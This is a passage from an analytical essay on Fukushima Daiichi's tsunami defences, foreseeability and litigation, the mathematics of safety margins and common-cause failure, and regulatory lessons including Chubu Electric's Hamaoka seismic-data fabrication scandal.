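However, a careful designer would not have trusted the simulation to within 0.7 m. If the calculated height had been 8% greater, water would have come over the front of the site, and the JSCE manual accepted fault models whose errors along a coast typically reached a factor of 1.45. Yoshioka and colleagues take the published heights to be nominal values with no allowance for error, and they also think TEPCO would have needed extra margin. The engineers had also proposed more than a wall in the south. Whether the longer breakwater and a wall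 several metres high would have stopped the 2011 tsunami depends on design details that nobody had worked out.

TEPCO could have prepared measures that would work whichever direction the water came from. Yoshioka and colleagues accept that a large seawall could not have been built in two or three years, but calculate that the operators could have prevented the meltdowns with spare batteries, mobile high-voltage generators, replacement seawater pumps and regular training for a total loss of power. TEPCO could have had all of this ready within one or two years, without a new safety review. The timing during the accident would have been tight, since workers would have had to restore battery power within about two hours of the tsunami and AC power within about half a day. The group also had the benefit of hindsight, although it tried to choose only measures that a specialist could have proposed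 beforehand.

The US National Research Council was more doubtful, arguing that protection against a 10 m tsunami might have required extensive changes to the harbour and that moving generators and electrical equipment higher might not have been enough. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare this argument to that of a driver who follows too closely, hits the car ahead, and argues that the brakes might have failed anyway. Their comparison is fair for precautions in general. A wall built exactly to the 2008 water levels would probably have failed, but that does not mean the accident was unavoidable.

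### Foreseeability before the investigators and the courts

Much of the argument over foreseeability is about which event TEPCO had to foresee. TEPCO argues, correctly, that no official body in Japan had predicted an earthquake that would break so many segments at once, and that the 2011 earthquake matched neither the 2002 assessment nor Satake's models of the 869 earthquake. Even the long-term evaluation that the Headquarters published in January 2011 did not include such a joint rupture.

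Yoshioka and colleagues reply that the plant's safety depended on the height of the water, whatever earthquake caused it. Any tsunami above 10 m would have flooded the buildings, and they count three warnings of such a tsunami: the map of 1999, the doubled height of 2000 and the calculation of 2008. They also report the IAEA's findings that Japan's practice until 2006 of considering only past local events was contrary to international standards, and that planners should have allowed for earthquakes as large as those in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. As evidence that others allowed for such earthquakes, Yoshioka and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which NOAA simulated magnitude 9.3 earthquakes around the Pacific, including one at the Japan Trench, to estimate tsunami heights at Pearl Harbor.

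The critics have the better argument here, because a designer who knows that water above a certain height will disable the plant does not need to predict which earthquake will cause such a flood. But calculating that a flood is possible does not establish how likely managers should have considered it, and the courts have disagreed about that.

The only criminal case ended in acquittals. In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court cleared Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata of professional negligence. The High Court upheld the verdict, as reported in The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima*. The case against Katsumata ended when he died in 2024. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from an anti-nuclear group.

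A group of 42 shareholders had more success at first. They sued five former managers on the company's behalf, arguing that better precautions would have prevented the disaster. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, then almost $100 billion. *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima* (Johnston, 2022) reported that no court had held the former management liable before, and that the main dispute was whether the 2002 assessment was credible. The award did not strictly contradict the acquittals, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof.

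The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. It found that the managers could not have foreseen a tsunami of the size that struck the plant, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). JURIST attributes a predicted height of 15.6 m to the 2002 assessment, but the assessment contained a magnitude and a probability, and TEPCO calculated the 15.7 m height in 2008. The High Court also rejected the shareholders' appeal for 22 trillion yen. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, TerraDaily reported, and no decision appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

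In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the government was not liable to evacuees for failing to make TEPCO act. The Osaka District Court followed this ruling on 2 September 2026. It saw a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened anyway, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). A court can accept this argument about causation even if it believes that the tsunami was foreseeable. The argument is much stronger if the precaution the court considers is a seawall on the south side than if it is mobile generators and spare pumps.

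TEPCO itself continues to pay compensation because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for damage regardless of fault, so evacuees don't have to prove that anyone foresaw the tsunami. The 221 plaintiffs in the Osaka case sought 2.9 billion yen from TEPCO and the state together, and the court awarded about 90 million yen to 103 of them. The plaintiffs plan to appeal, according to Zhang's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026). Another group of evacuees had settled with the company a week earlier, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). In late October the Tokyo District Court awarded 212 residents 63 million yen, an average of about 300,000 yen each, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026).

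## What a safety margin buys, and what happens beyond it

The safety factors for nuclear plants cover shaking but not tsunamis. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a factor of 1.5 for ground motion and ask why Fukushima Daiichi had no similar factor for flooding, even though tsunami estimates are much more uncertain. But how much protection a factor of 1.5 gives depends on how steeply the hazard curve falls.

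### What a factor of 1.5 is worth

Over a limited range, many hazard curves are close to a power law:

$$H(x) = k_0\,x^{-k}$$

*H*(*x*) is the yearly rate at which the load exceeds *x*. Its graph on log-log axes is a straight line with steepness *k*. Building for 1.5 times the load divides the rate of overload by $1.5^k$.

| Steepness *k* | A factor of 1.5 divides the rate by | Factor needed to divide the rate by 10 |
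|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 11 | 1.5 |

The steepness for tsunamis follows roughly from two seismological relations. In Abe's formula, an earthquake two magnitude units larger produces a wave ten times as high. On a Gutenberg–Richter line with *b* = 1, earthquakes that much larger are a hundred times rarer. The rate of exceeding a given wave height is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the height, so *k* is 2, until the magnitudes approach the region's upper limit.

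At Fukushima Daiichi, a tsunami had to be 8.7 m high to reach the 10 m ground at the design tide, about twice the 4.4 m that TEPCO had calculated. With *k* = 2, a tsunami that high occurs about a quarter as often as one of 4.4 m. If the design height of 5.7 m had a return period of 1,000 years, the return period for 10 m would be about 4,000 years. With *k* = 6, the same 4.3 m of extra height would have raised the return period to 60,000 years.

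The effect of a margin also depends on the shape of the tail, which need not follow a power law. At the invented harbour used earlier, multiplying the 10,000-year level by 1.5 divides the rate of exceedance by about 6 if *ξ* is 0.2 and by 86 if *ξ* is zero. If *ξ* is −0.2, the sea can never reach the higher level.

### Fragility curves

These calculations assume that a component survives every load up to its capacity and fails at every load above it. In reality, nobody knows the exact capacity of a wall or a pump. A fragility curve gives the probability that a component fails, as a function of the load on it. Engineers often use the form

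$$P(\text{failure} \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(x/m)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *m* is the median capacity, the load at which failure is as likely as not, and *β* is the spread of capacity on a logarithmic scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *β* = 0.4, the true capacity has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 1.5 of the median. The component has a 4% chance of failing at half its median capacity and a 96% chance at twice that capacity.

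Analysts calculate a yearly failure rate by dividing the possible loads into bands. They multiply the yearly rate of loads in each band by the chance of failure in that band, then add the results. The next table shows this calculation for *k* = 3, *β* = 0.4 and a median capacity equal to the 1-in-10,000-year load.

| Load, as a multiple of median capacity | Loads per million years | Average chance of failure | Failures per million years |
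|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 5,600 | 0.5% | 27 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 563 | 10% | 57 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 137 | 34% | 47 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 70 | 65% | 46 |
| Above 1.5 | 30 | 94% | 28 |

The total is 205 failures per million years, or about 2 in 10,000 per year. This is twice the rate at which the load exceeds the median capacity. Nearly two thirds of the failures happen at loads below the median capacity, because smaller loads are much more common.

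With a power-law hazard curve, there is a shortcut. If the capacity were known to be *c*, the failure rate would be $k_0c^{-k}$. Averaging this over all the values that *c* might have gives

$$\lambda = H(m)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}k^2\beta^2\right)$$

In the example, the exponent is 0.72 and the multiplier is 2.05, which agrees with the table. The United States and Japan aim to keep core damage below once in 10,000 years per reactor, and Canada below once in 100,000, according to the IAEA's *Design Considerations for Nuclear Power Plants Against Tsunamis*. A single component that fails twice in 10,000 years is compatible with these goals only if its failure rarely leads to core damage.

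The formula also shows how uncertainty about capacity can cancel the benefit of a safety factor. Suppose an engineer sets the median capacity at 1.5 times the design load, with *β* = 0.4. For *k* = 2 or 3, the component fails about 0.6 times as often as the load exceeds the design value. For *k* = 6, the factor of 1.5 divides the rate by 11, but the uncertainty multiplies it by 18, so the component fails 1.6 times as often. For a similar reason, Hadjian (2004), in *Earthquake Reliability of Structures*, objects to designing for one earthquake or one return period. A structure is exposed to every level of shaking that can occur at its site, so its reliability depends on the whole hazard curve.

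The formula is only as accurate as its straight-line fit to the hazard curve. In *Accurate application and second-order improvement of the SAC/FEMA probabilistic formats* (2014), Vamvatsikos warns that engineers who apply the formula blindly can get errors of more than 100%, and attributes these mainly to the power-law fit. Vamvatsikos's *Derivation of new SAC/FEMA performance evaluation solutions with second-order hazard approximation* (2013) adds a term for the curve's bend. Using a quadratic this way is safer than fitting a quadratic to three earthquake counts, because it describes a hazard curve that analysts have already calculated and doesn't extend it.

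Whether the straight line overstates or understates the failure rate depends on how the true hazard curve bends. If the curve steepens steadily towards higher loads, a line that touches it at the median capacity lies above it everywhere else, so the line overstates the failure rate and is the safer model. The *k* = 6 result is probably too high for this reason, since most of its failures occur at less than half the median capacity, where the true curve may be much flatter. The line is the more dangerous model if the curve flattens again at high loads, for example on a coast with frequent small tsunamis and a rare giant one. A line fitted to the small tsunamis would pass far below the true rate of the giant one.

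### Why structures survive more shaking than their design level

In a linear-elastic check, an engineer calculates the forces in a structure as if it always sprang back to its original shape, and compares them with its strength. The structure passes if nothing yields. The check gives no information about what happens at loads that cause yielding, because the structure then no longer springs back fully.

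A well-built steel or reinforced-concrete frame keeps most of its resistance as it deforms beyond the yield point, so it doesn't collapse at once. The deformation also absorbs energy. A structure's ductility *μ* is the largest displacement it can survive divided by its displacement at yield. Its force-reduction factor *R* is the force that would act on it if it stayed elastic, divided by the force at which it yields.

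A flexible structure moves about the same distance in an earthquake whether it yields or not, so $R = \mu$. With a ductility of 4, it can survive shaking four times as strong as the shaking that makes it yield. For stiffer structures, engineers often assume instead that the yielding structure must absorb the same energy as an elastic one. Equating the areas under the two force-displacement curves gives

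$$R = \sqrt{2\mu - 1}$$

or 2.6 for a ductility of 4. Very stiff structures gain almost nothing. Brittle parts have no such reserve either.

Building codes already use this reserve. They let engineers design an ordinary building for a fraction of the elastic force and accept that a strong earthquake will damage it. Nuclear designers mostly keep important structures elastic at the design level, so the ductility is still available if the shaking is stronger. Materials also tend to be stronger than their specifications. In Japan, engineers calculated the earthquake load by several methods and used the most demanding result. The IAEA reports that one of them applied a constant sideways force more than three times that in conventional building codes.

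The 2011 earthquake tested these margins. At the base of Unit 2, the east–west shaking peaked at 550 gal (a gal is 1 cm/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity). This was 2.2 times the original design value of 250 gal, which a 2008 review had raised to 438 gal. The tsunami, at about 13 m, exceeded its design height of 5.7 m by a similar factor, 2.3, but the consequences were very different.

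All twelve available emergency diesel generators started after the earthquake. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later suggested that the shaking might have caused a reactor coolant leak and disabled generators in Unit 1. The IAEA rejects both suggestions, partly because records show that the generators stopped right after the seawater pumps did. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) notes that flooding and radioactive contamination prevented a full inspection of the buildings.

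Equipment built to ordinary standards did much worse. The switches and pylons that brought in power from the grid were designed to a general industrial guide, and the earthquake cut every line to the plant. Six of the seven lines came from the same substation, and several shared pylons. The collapse of one pylon cut both lines to Units 5 and 6.

### The cliff edge at 10 m

A switchboard works normally while it is dry and fails when seawater reaches its live parts, with no equivalent of yielding in between, so its fragility curve is almost vertical. In the formula, a small *β* lowers the failure rate, because the component survives every load below its threshold. But a small error in the estimated water level can change the outcome completely, and everything on the same floor has nearly the same threshold.

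Nuclear engineers call such a point a cliff edge, which the IAEA defines as an abrupt change in the state of a plant after a small change in one of its conditions. *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks* (Saji, 2014) finds that Fukushima Daiichi had the necessary margin against shaking but a large cliff edge for tsunamis, beyond which the radiological consequences rose by several orders of magnitude.

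The cliff edge was at ground level. TEPCO had designed the plant as a "dry site", where safety equipment stands above the highest design flood, so the design did not require watertight buildings. Most of the generators were in basements, at a level the National Research Council puts only 2 m above the Onahama mark, lower than the original design tsunami. These generators could stay dry only while no water crossed the ground at 10 m. In 2011 water entered through truck entrances, the generators' air intakes, equipment hatches, and openings for pipes and cables.

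A flood below 10 m would have stopped the seawater pumps but left operators some time to restore cooling. Workers at Fukushima Daini restored cooling after the tsunami disabled most of that plant's seawater pumps and generators. Their control rooms still had power, and they replaced damaged motors, laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown within four days.

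### One flood and many failures

Nuclear plants have spare equipment in case something breaks. But two generators are much safer than one only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of *n* generators has a chance *p* of failing when the grid goes down, and there is a chance *q* that one event disables them all. The chance of having no generator is

$$P = q + (1-q)\,p^n$$

With *p* at 1 in 100 and *q* at 1 in 1,000, the risk is 110 in 10,000 with one generator, 11 with two and 10 with three. Further generators barely reduce the risk, because almost all of what remains comes from the common cause. They help only if some of the generators can survive the event that disables the others.

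Fukushima Daiichi had 13 generators. The flood submerged the six in the turbine-building basements of Units 1 to 4. Two air-cooled generators, which TEPCO had added for Units 2 and 4 in the 1990s, stayed dry on the ground floor of another building and did not depend on the seawater pumps. But their switchboards were in the basement and flooded, so the generators could not deliver power. Most of the others needed seawater for cooling, so they would have stopped even in dry rooms once the pumps at 4 m failed. Only one generator, at Unit 6, continued to supply power.

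The water also reached the batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4, which left their operators without most instruments and lights. Unit 3's batteries were half a floor higher and kept working until they ran down. According to the IAEA, the power supply design formally met the agency's requirements, which included surviving any single failure. The designers had varied the cooling and the location of some generators, but nobody had systematically checked what a single flood could disable.

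The four plants that the tsunami hit show why it matters which power supplies fail together. The levels in the table come from the National Research Council, and the losses come from Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who count six main grid lines at Daiichi.

| Plant | Water level | Ground level | Level of most generators | Generators lost | Grid lines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 13 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 2 m | 12 of 13 | 6 of 6 |
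| Fukushima Daini | 9 m | 12 m | 3 m | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
| Onagawa | 13 m | 14.8 m | 14.8 m | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.4 m | 8 m | 8 m | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Daini had generators almost as low as Daiichi's and lost most of them, but one grid line survived. Tokai Daini lost its grid connection but kept two generators. Units 1 to 4 at Daiichi had no grid power and no usable generator. The losses include a generator at Daiichi and a line at Daini that were out of service for maintenance.

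TEPCO's risk assessment could not have revealed this problem. In November 2010 the company estimated the frequency of core damage at Unit 1 as 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or once in 26 million years. The calculation covered equipment failures but left out fires, floods, earthquakes and tsunamis. It treated a long loss of power as very unlikely, because it assumed that grid power had a 95% chance of returning within 30 minutes and that a neighbouring unit could help. In March 2011, grid power took about nine days to return, and the neighbouring units had flooded too.

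Even a rough allowance for tsunamis would have changed the result. The IAEA cites a 2006 TEPCO estimate that a tsunami higher than 6 m had a less than 1% chance of occurring in 50 years, or at most about 1 in 5,000 per year. If the true rate was close to that limit and only one such flood in ten led to a meltdown, tsunamis alone would have caused core damage at about 500 times the published rate.

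The plant had also had a warning in 1991, when a corroded pipe in Unit 1's turbine building leaked seawater at 20 cubic metres an hour and the water entered a generator room through the door and cable openings. Given this leak, the IAEA puts the yearly chance of flooding the generators, batteries and switchgear at 1 in 1,000 or more per reactor. That is about 25,000 times the published core damage frequency, and such a flood would probably have led to core damage.

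### Whether cheap measures would have been enough

Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that the plant failed because of where its generators were placed. They think generators 6 m above the ground at the reactors would probably have survived, and that putting them there would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The generators would have been safer still at about 30 m, the height of the original bluff. To show that TEPCO could have acted quickly, they cite a power failure on the Greek island of Thera in 2013, when ferries brought generators from another island in less than 24 hours.

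Six metres, or 16 m above the Onahama mark, would have been only just enough. That is half a metre above the highest water around Units 1 to 4 and a metre below the highest to the southwest. The bluff would have been out of the water's reach. But the two generators that stayed dry still couldn't deliver power, which suggests that moving generators alone would not have been enough. The flood damaged all the high-voltage switchgear in Units 1 to 5 and most of the low-voltage distribution boards. The IAEA concludes that this switchgear could not have supplied power to the necessary equipment even if the grid or the generators had been working.

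Repair crews also had little time. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote estimates that core damage began 4 to 7 hours after the loss of power in Unit 1, 36 to 50 hours after in Unit 3, and 75 to 85 hours after in Unit 2. Generators that arrived within a day, as they did on Thera, would have been too late for Unit 1 but could have helped the other two if workers had found somewhere dry to connect them.

The National Research Council's list of measures is therefore better than raising the generators alone. It also includes raising the batteries and switchgear, protecting the seawater pumps, sealing the building entrances and keeping spare equipment on higher ground. Despite its doubts, the council thought these measures might have reduced the damage and given operators more time to restore power. It did not estimate how likely they were to succeed.

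Units 5 and 6 provide the best evidence that they could have worked. The surviving generator at Unit 6 was air-cooled and stood on the ground floor of a separate building, on ground 3 m higher than at Units 1 to 4, and its switchgear stayed dry. Workers connected it to Unit 5 with a cable that TEPCO had prepared for emergencies, and by about 5 a.m. the next day operators could read the reactor's instruments again. The National Research Council considers this generator a key reason both reactors survived without fuel damage. The reactors were also easier to save because both had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake, so their fuel gave off less heat.

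## When following the approved procedure is taken as proof of safety

Fukushima Daiichi's tsunami defences were formally in order in March 2011. TEPCO had calculated the water level with the JSCE method and adapted its seawater pumps to the result, and the regulator, NISA, had not ordered it to do more. But using the method meant assuming that each segment of the Japan Trench had already produced its largest possible earthquake.

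### How a manual became a standard

JSCE is a professional society with no legal power over nuclear plants. After one of its committees published the manual in February 2002, the utilities applied it to their plants and reported the results to NISA. NISA did not object, but it did not write the results into the licences either, so Daiichi's licence still gave 3.122 m nine years later. The government's 2006 guidelines did not explain which extremely rare tsunamis to allow for, so utilities used the JSCE manual, the detailed procedure available.

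From then on, a reviewer could examine a tsunami study thoroughly and still miss its weakest point, the magnitude 7.9 that the manual gave for the sea floor off Fukushima. The reviewer could check the match with historical heights, the grid and the variation of the fault, but these checks only tested how the study applied the method. They could not reveal that a larger earthquake was possible there.

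The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident criticised the committee for lacking independence. Power companies had paid for the research behind the method, and more than half of the committee's members and secretaries came from the companies or their affiliates. Industry influence may have made the committee less willing to choose larger earthquakes, but it isn't a full explanation, because leading academic tsunami researchers sat on the committee too, and many seismologists outside it also believed that old sea floor does not produce giant earthquakes.

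A more lasting problem was that nobody had the job of revisiting the assumption. JSCE left this to the engineers who used the manual, TEPCO's managers sent the question back to JSCE in 2008, and NISA waited for TEPCO's final report. Each decision was defensible by itself, but together they kept the magnitude 7.9 assumption in place.

An error in a shared manual can also affect every plant that uses it, just as one flood can disable all the generators in a shared basement. If every utility had chosen its own earthquakes, some would probably have chosen larger ones. Even so, the manual made Daiichi safer. The calculated tsunami height rose from 3.5 m to 5.7 m, and NISA could compare results between plants.

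International guidance did not correct the error. Japan's earlier practice of considering only past local events fell short of IAEA standards, but those standards do not bind member states. IAEA reviewers visiting NISA in 2007 suggested a more systematic approach to accidents beyond the design basis; Japanese utilities were taking measures against such accidents voluntarily. Foreign readers had little reason to distrust the tsunami manual. The IAEA's guide to flood hazards, published eight months after the accident, describes the JSCE method in an annex on national practice.

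### Which reforms reduce the dependence on one model

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Its new standards took effect in July 2013 and apply to existing plants, so an operator can no longer keep a 1960s figure in its licence as knowledge improves. Operators must consider several kinds of tsunami source, including landslides, and keep the water off the site. They must also protect important buildings against water that gets in anyway, and keep mobile generators and pumps in case the fixed ones fail.

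These requirements depend on the tsunami model to different degrees. Engineers take the height of a sea wall directly from the model, and the wall gives full protection only against water that stays below its top. A watertight door keeps water out until the pressure exceeds what it can bear. A generator parked on a hill does not depend on the model at all, as long as the water reaches neither the generator nor the switchboard it powers.

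The 2016 edition of JSCE's method added probabilistic analysis, which can give a disputed earthquake partial weight instead of excluding it. This improves on the 2002 method, but someone still has to include the earthquake among those the analysis considers. The NRA asks operators to estimate how often a tsunami would exceed their design level, but it uses the estimate only for reference, so the design still comes from a deterministic worst case.

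In September 2011 the Central Disaster Prevention Council, which had earlier left the trench off Fukushima out of its scenarios, introduced a two-level system for towns and coasts. Level 1 covers tsunamis that return every few decades to a little over a century, and local governments build sea walls against them. Level 2 covers the largest tsunami that scientists consider possible, and local governments prepare for it by planning evacuation routes, shelters and land use. A wall built to the 100-year level has a 39% chance of meeting a higher wave within 50 years, a risk the planners accept. The system makes survival less dependent on the wall, but it still relies on models because the Level 2 flood map also comes from a simulation. In 2011 the tsunami killed people in places that older maps had shown as safe.

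Europe's "stress tests" of 2011 and 2012 went furthest in separating safety from the hazard estimate. Regulators told operators to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, however improbable that was, and to report what flood level or strength of shaking would make the plant lose its essential functions. Operators can answer this without knowing how often such floods or earthquakes occur. For Fukushima Daiichi, the flood level would have been about 6 m for the seawater pumps and 10 m for nearly everything else, and an engineer could have read both figures from the site drawings. The hazard model is needed afterwards, to decide whether 10 m is enough.

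The IAEA added a similar idea to its design requirements in 2016. A new plant must have an adequate margin against natural hazards larger than those in its design basis, at least for the equipment that prevents a large release of radioactivity. A 2024 IAEA guide covers accidents beyond the design basis in more detail. National regulators still decide how much margin is adequate.

Regulation in the United States shows how dependence on a model can return. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators for events beyond the design basis, and had them recalculate their flood hazards. A draft rule would have required the portable equipment to withstand the recalculated floods, but the commissioners voted three to two in January 2019 to remove this requirement. Where the new flood level is higher than the old one, the rule itself does not ensure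 that the portable pumps would survive the flood they are needed for.

### The Hamaoka data

All of these reforms assume that operators do their calculations the way they describe them. Chubu Electric Power did not do so at its Hamaoka nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant stands above the Nankai Trough, where seismologists expect a great earthquake. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chubu shut down the reactors in 2011 at the government's request and later built a 22 m sea wall. The company applied to the NRA for a safety review of Unit 4 in February 2014 and of Unit 3 in June 2015.

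The review depended on the standard ground motion, the strongest shaking that the rules require a plant to withstand. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for the anti-nuclear group CNIC, explains how engineers simulate it. They treat the fault as a plane and model how it breaks. Part of the calculation is random, so each run produces a somewhat different seismic wave for the same earthquake. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves, averaged their spectra (the strength of the shaking at each period of vibration) and chose the wave closest to the average as representative.

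This procedure is not especially cautious, even when engineers follow it honestly. A representative wave close to the average is weaker than roughly half of the simulated ones, so the caution has to come from the choice of earthquake. Kamisawa objects that such a wave is too crude a test for a nuclear plant.

Chubu did not follow the procedure. From 2012 at the latest, its staff had many sets of 20 waves generated and submitted the set whose representative wave suited them. After 2018 they also chose the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others so that the chosen wave would be closest to the average. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Chubu asked a contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

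A simplified calculation with an invented spread shows roughly how much freedom this allowed. Suppose each wave has a single strength, and about two thirds of the waves lie within a factor of 1.35 of the middle value. If an engineer draws one set of 20 waves and keeps it, the representative wave is usually within about 7% of the middle value. If the engineer instead draws 50 sets, or 1,000 waves, and keeps the set with the weakest representative, the result is about 15% too low. With 1,500 sets, or 30,000 waves, it is a little over 20% too low.

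Working backwards can lower the design load much more. The 20 weakest waves out of 1,000 form a set whose average is about half the median of all 1,000, and the wave closest to that average passes the test. On a power-law hazard curve with a steepness of 3, halving the design load makes an overload eight times as frequent. Chubu had less freedom than this, because a real wave that is weak at one period of vibration may be strong at another.

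The second practice started in May 2018, when the NRA asked Chubu to make the more severe assumption that earthquakes on the A-17 fault, just west of the plant, could begin 5 km below the surface instead of 8 km. Kamisawa guesses that Chubu wanted to avoid going far beyond 1,200 gal, the horizontal design motion it had derived for Units 1 to 4 by another method. The strongest horizontal motion Chubu presented for the A-17 fault was 1,115 gal, which is consistent with the guess but doesn't prove it.

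The NRA called Chubu's ground motion "generally appropriate" in 2023, after nine years of review in which it had not discovered how Chubu chose the waves. It learned of the practice in February 2025 through a tip from outside the company and began hearings that May. In December Chubu told the NRA it had confirmed the misconduct, and on 5 January 2026 it informed the public. The NRA suspended the review two days later. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the head of Chubu's nuclear department said there had probably been an intention "to make the seismic motion appear smaller".

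Three investigations have since examined the same 225 ground-motion assessments:

| Investigation | Findings |
|---|---|
| Chubu's own report, 31 March 2026 | Repeated sets in at least 105 cases. Working backwards in 80 cases according to interviews, with documents confirming 3. In 77 cases, documents did not show which practice staff had used. |
| NRA secretariat, 1 July 2026 | Chubu rewrote data for 69 cases after the hearings had begun. |
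| Independent committee of lawyers, September 2026 | Improper practices in at least 208 cases. Too few records to judge the other 17. |

Some figures in Chubu's report come from documents and others from interviews, so the groups overlap and cannot be added together. The secretariat's inspectors also found that Chubu had kept almost no records of how it set the ground motion, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up.

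The committee found that staff felt under pressure from senior management because the restart was behind schedule. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that employees questioned the data in 2019 and 2021, and that senior managers dismissed their concerns. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) adds that the committee confirmed false explanations and concealment. On 14 September Chubu announced that it would withdraw its applications and that its president and chairman would resign at the end of the month.

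On 26 November Chubu gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives. The heaviest penalty named in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, a Jiji Press report from that day, was half of two years' salary, for a former head of the nuclear civil engineering department.

The NRA had not announced a formal sanction by early December. Unnamed sources told Japanese media that its secretariat had rated the case at the most serious of four levels and that Chubu should learn its penalty before the end of the year. Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026) summarised these reports on 1 December.

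### Manipulation and honest error

The earthquake modelling for the Hamaoka plant also contained an honest error. In August 2009 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake shook Unit 5 nearly three times as hard as Units 1 to 4 and partly exceeded its design limits. Investigators then found a soft layer under Unit 5 that amplified the waves. Engineers had not known about the layer, and they could correct the model once they did. Chubu now uses a ground motion of 2,000 gal for the Unit 5 site and 1,200 gal for the others.

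The honest error may have led to the data manipulation. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said that the manipulation may have begun with Chubu's efforts to restart Unit 5 after the 2009 earthquake. The committee firmly established only that the practice existed by 2012.

The TEPCO and Chubu cases differ in whether the operator did what it told the regulator it was doing. JSCE printed its maximum magnitudes in the manual, where any seismologist could read them and object. TEPCO applied them openly and got an estimate of 5.7 m, which was far too low. Chubu described one way of choosing its waves to the NRA and used another, so the NRA could not have objected to the one it used. Although TEPCO had not misdescribed the method behind its 5.7 m estimate, it was less open about its 15.7 m result, which by its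 own account it first showed NISA four days before the tsunami.

Intent can still be hard to judge. The Nagoya broadcaster CBC, in *「独自の正当化理論が存在していた」* (2026), quotes the committee's finding that the company had its own "justification theory". People who misreport a procedure may believe that the plant is safe and that the paperwork is an obstacle. That would make the misconduct easier to understand, but the NRA would still have approved a number on false grounds.

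The two problems also need different checks. If NISA had repeated TEPCO's study according to the manual, it would have got about 5.7 m again. To find the error, a reviewer had to change the assumed earthquake. At Hamaoka, repeating the calculation would probably have been enough. If the NRA had generated its own sets of 20 waves, it should have found stronger shaking than Chubu in case after case. A 15% difference could be chance in one case but not in dozens.

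Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data after asking for the more severe assumption. On 24 November 2026 Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, called on the NRA to run its own analyses in future, and the agency declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in the party's newspaper *Akahata*. Independent analysis requires time and specialists. As a less demanding precaution, the regulator could choose the starting numbers for the random part of the simulation and have a sample of the runs repeated. The operator could then no longer select its waves, although it could still influence the result through other settings.

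### A straight line as the cautious choice

In radiation protection, regulators have based a rule on a straight line for decades. Under the linear no-threshold hypothesis, the added risk of cancer is

$$R = \alpha D$$

where *D* is the dose and *α* a constant, often put at about 5% per sievert for fatal cancer. Researchers can measure the risk at high doses, but at low doses any effect disappears among cancers from other causes. The line extends the measured risk down to zero dose. In this case the extrapolation runs towards small values instead of extreme ones, and the line is the cautious choice compared with any model in which small doses do no harm.

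Linear and threshold models can give different predictions when many people each receive a little more radiation. If 1,000 workers each get an extra 2 millisieverts a year for ten years, the linear model predicts one additional fatal cancer among them, while a model with a threshold above those doses predicts none. The duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) is based on the linear model's prediction.

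The NRC made the linear model an explicit assumption of its radiation standards in 1991. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC proposed dropping ALARA too. Its proposal would keep the linear model, although National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) notes that it would narrow where the model applies. The final rule is expected on 17 February 2027, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), so ALARA remains in the NRC's regulations for now.

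The NRC would keep the line but drop the duty that follows from it, which may seem inconsistent. Its case rests partly on the view that precautions at very low doses have become excessive, and partly on the wording of the duty. What is "reasonably" achievable is a matter of judgement, and the agency argues that this leads to selective or inconsistent enforcement. McDermott reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters it was "just removing the ambiguity". The NRC estimates that industry would save about $9.5 million a year.

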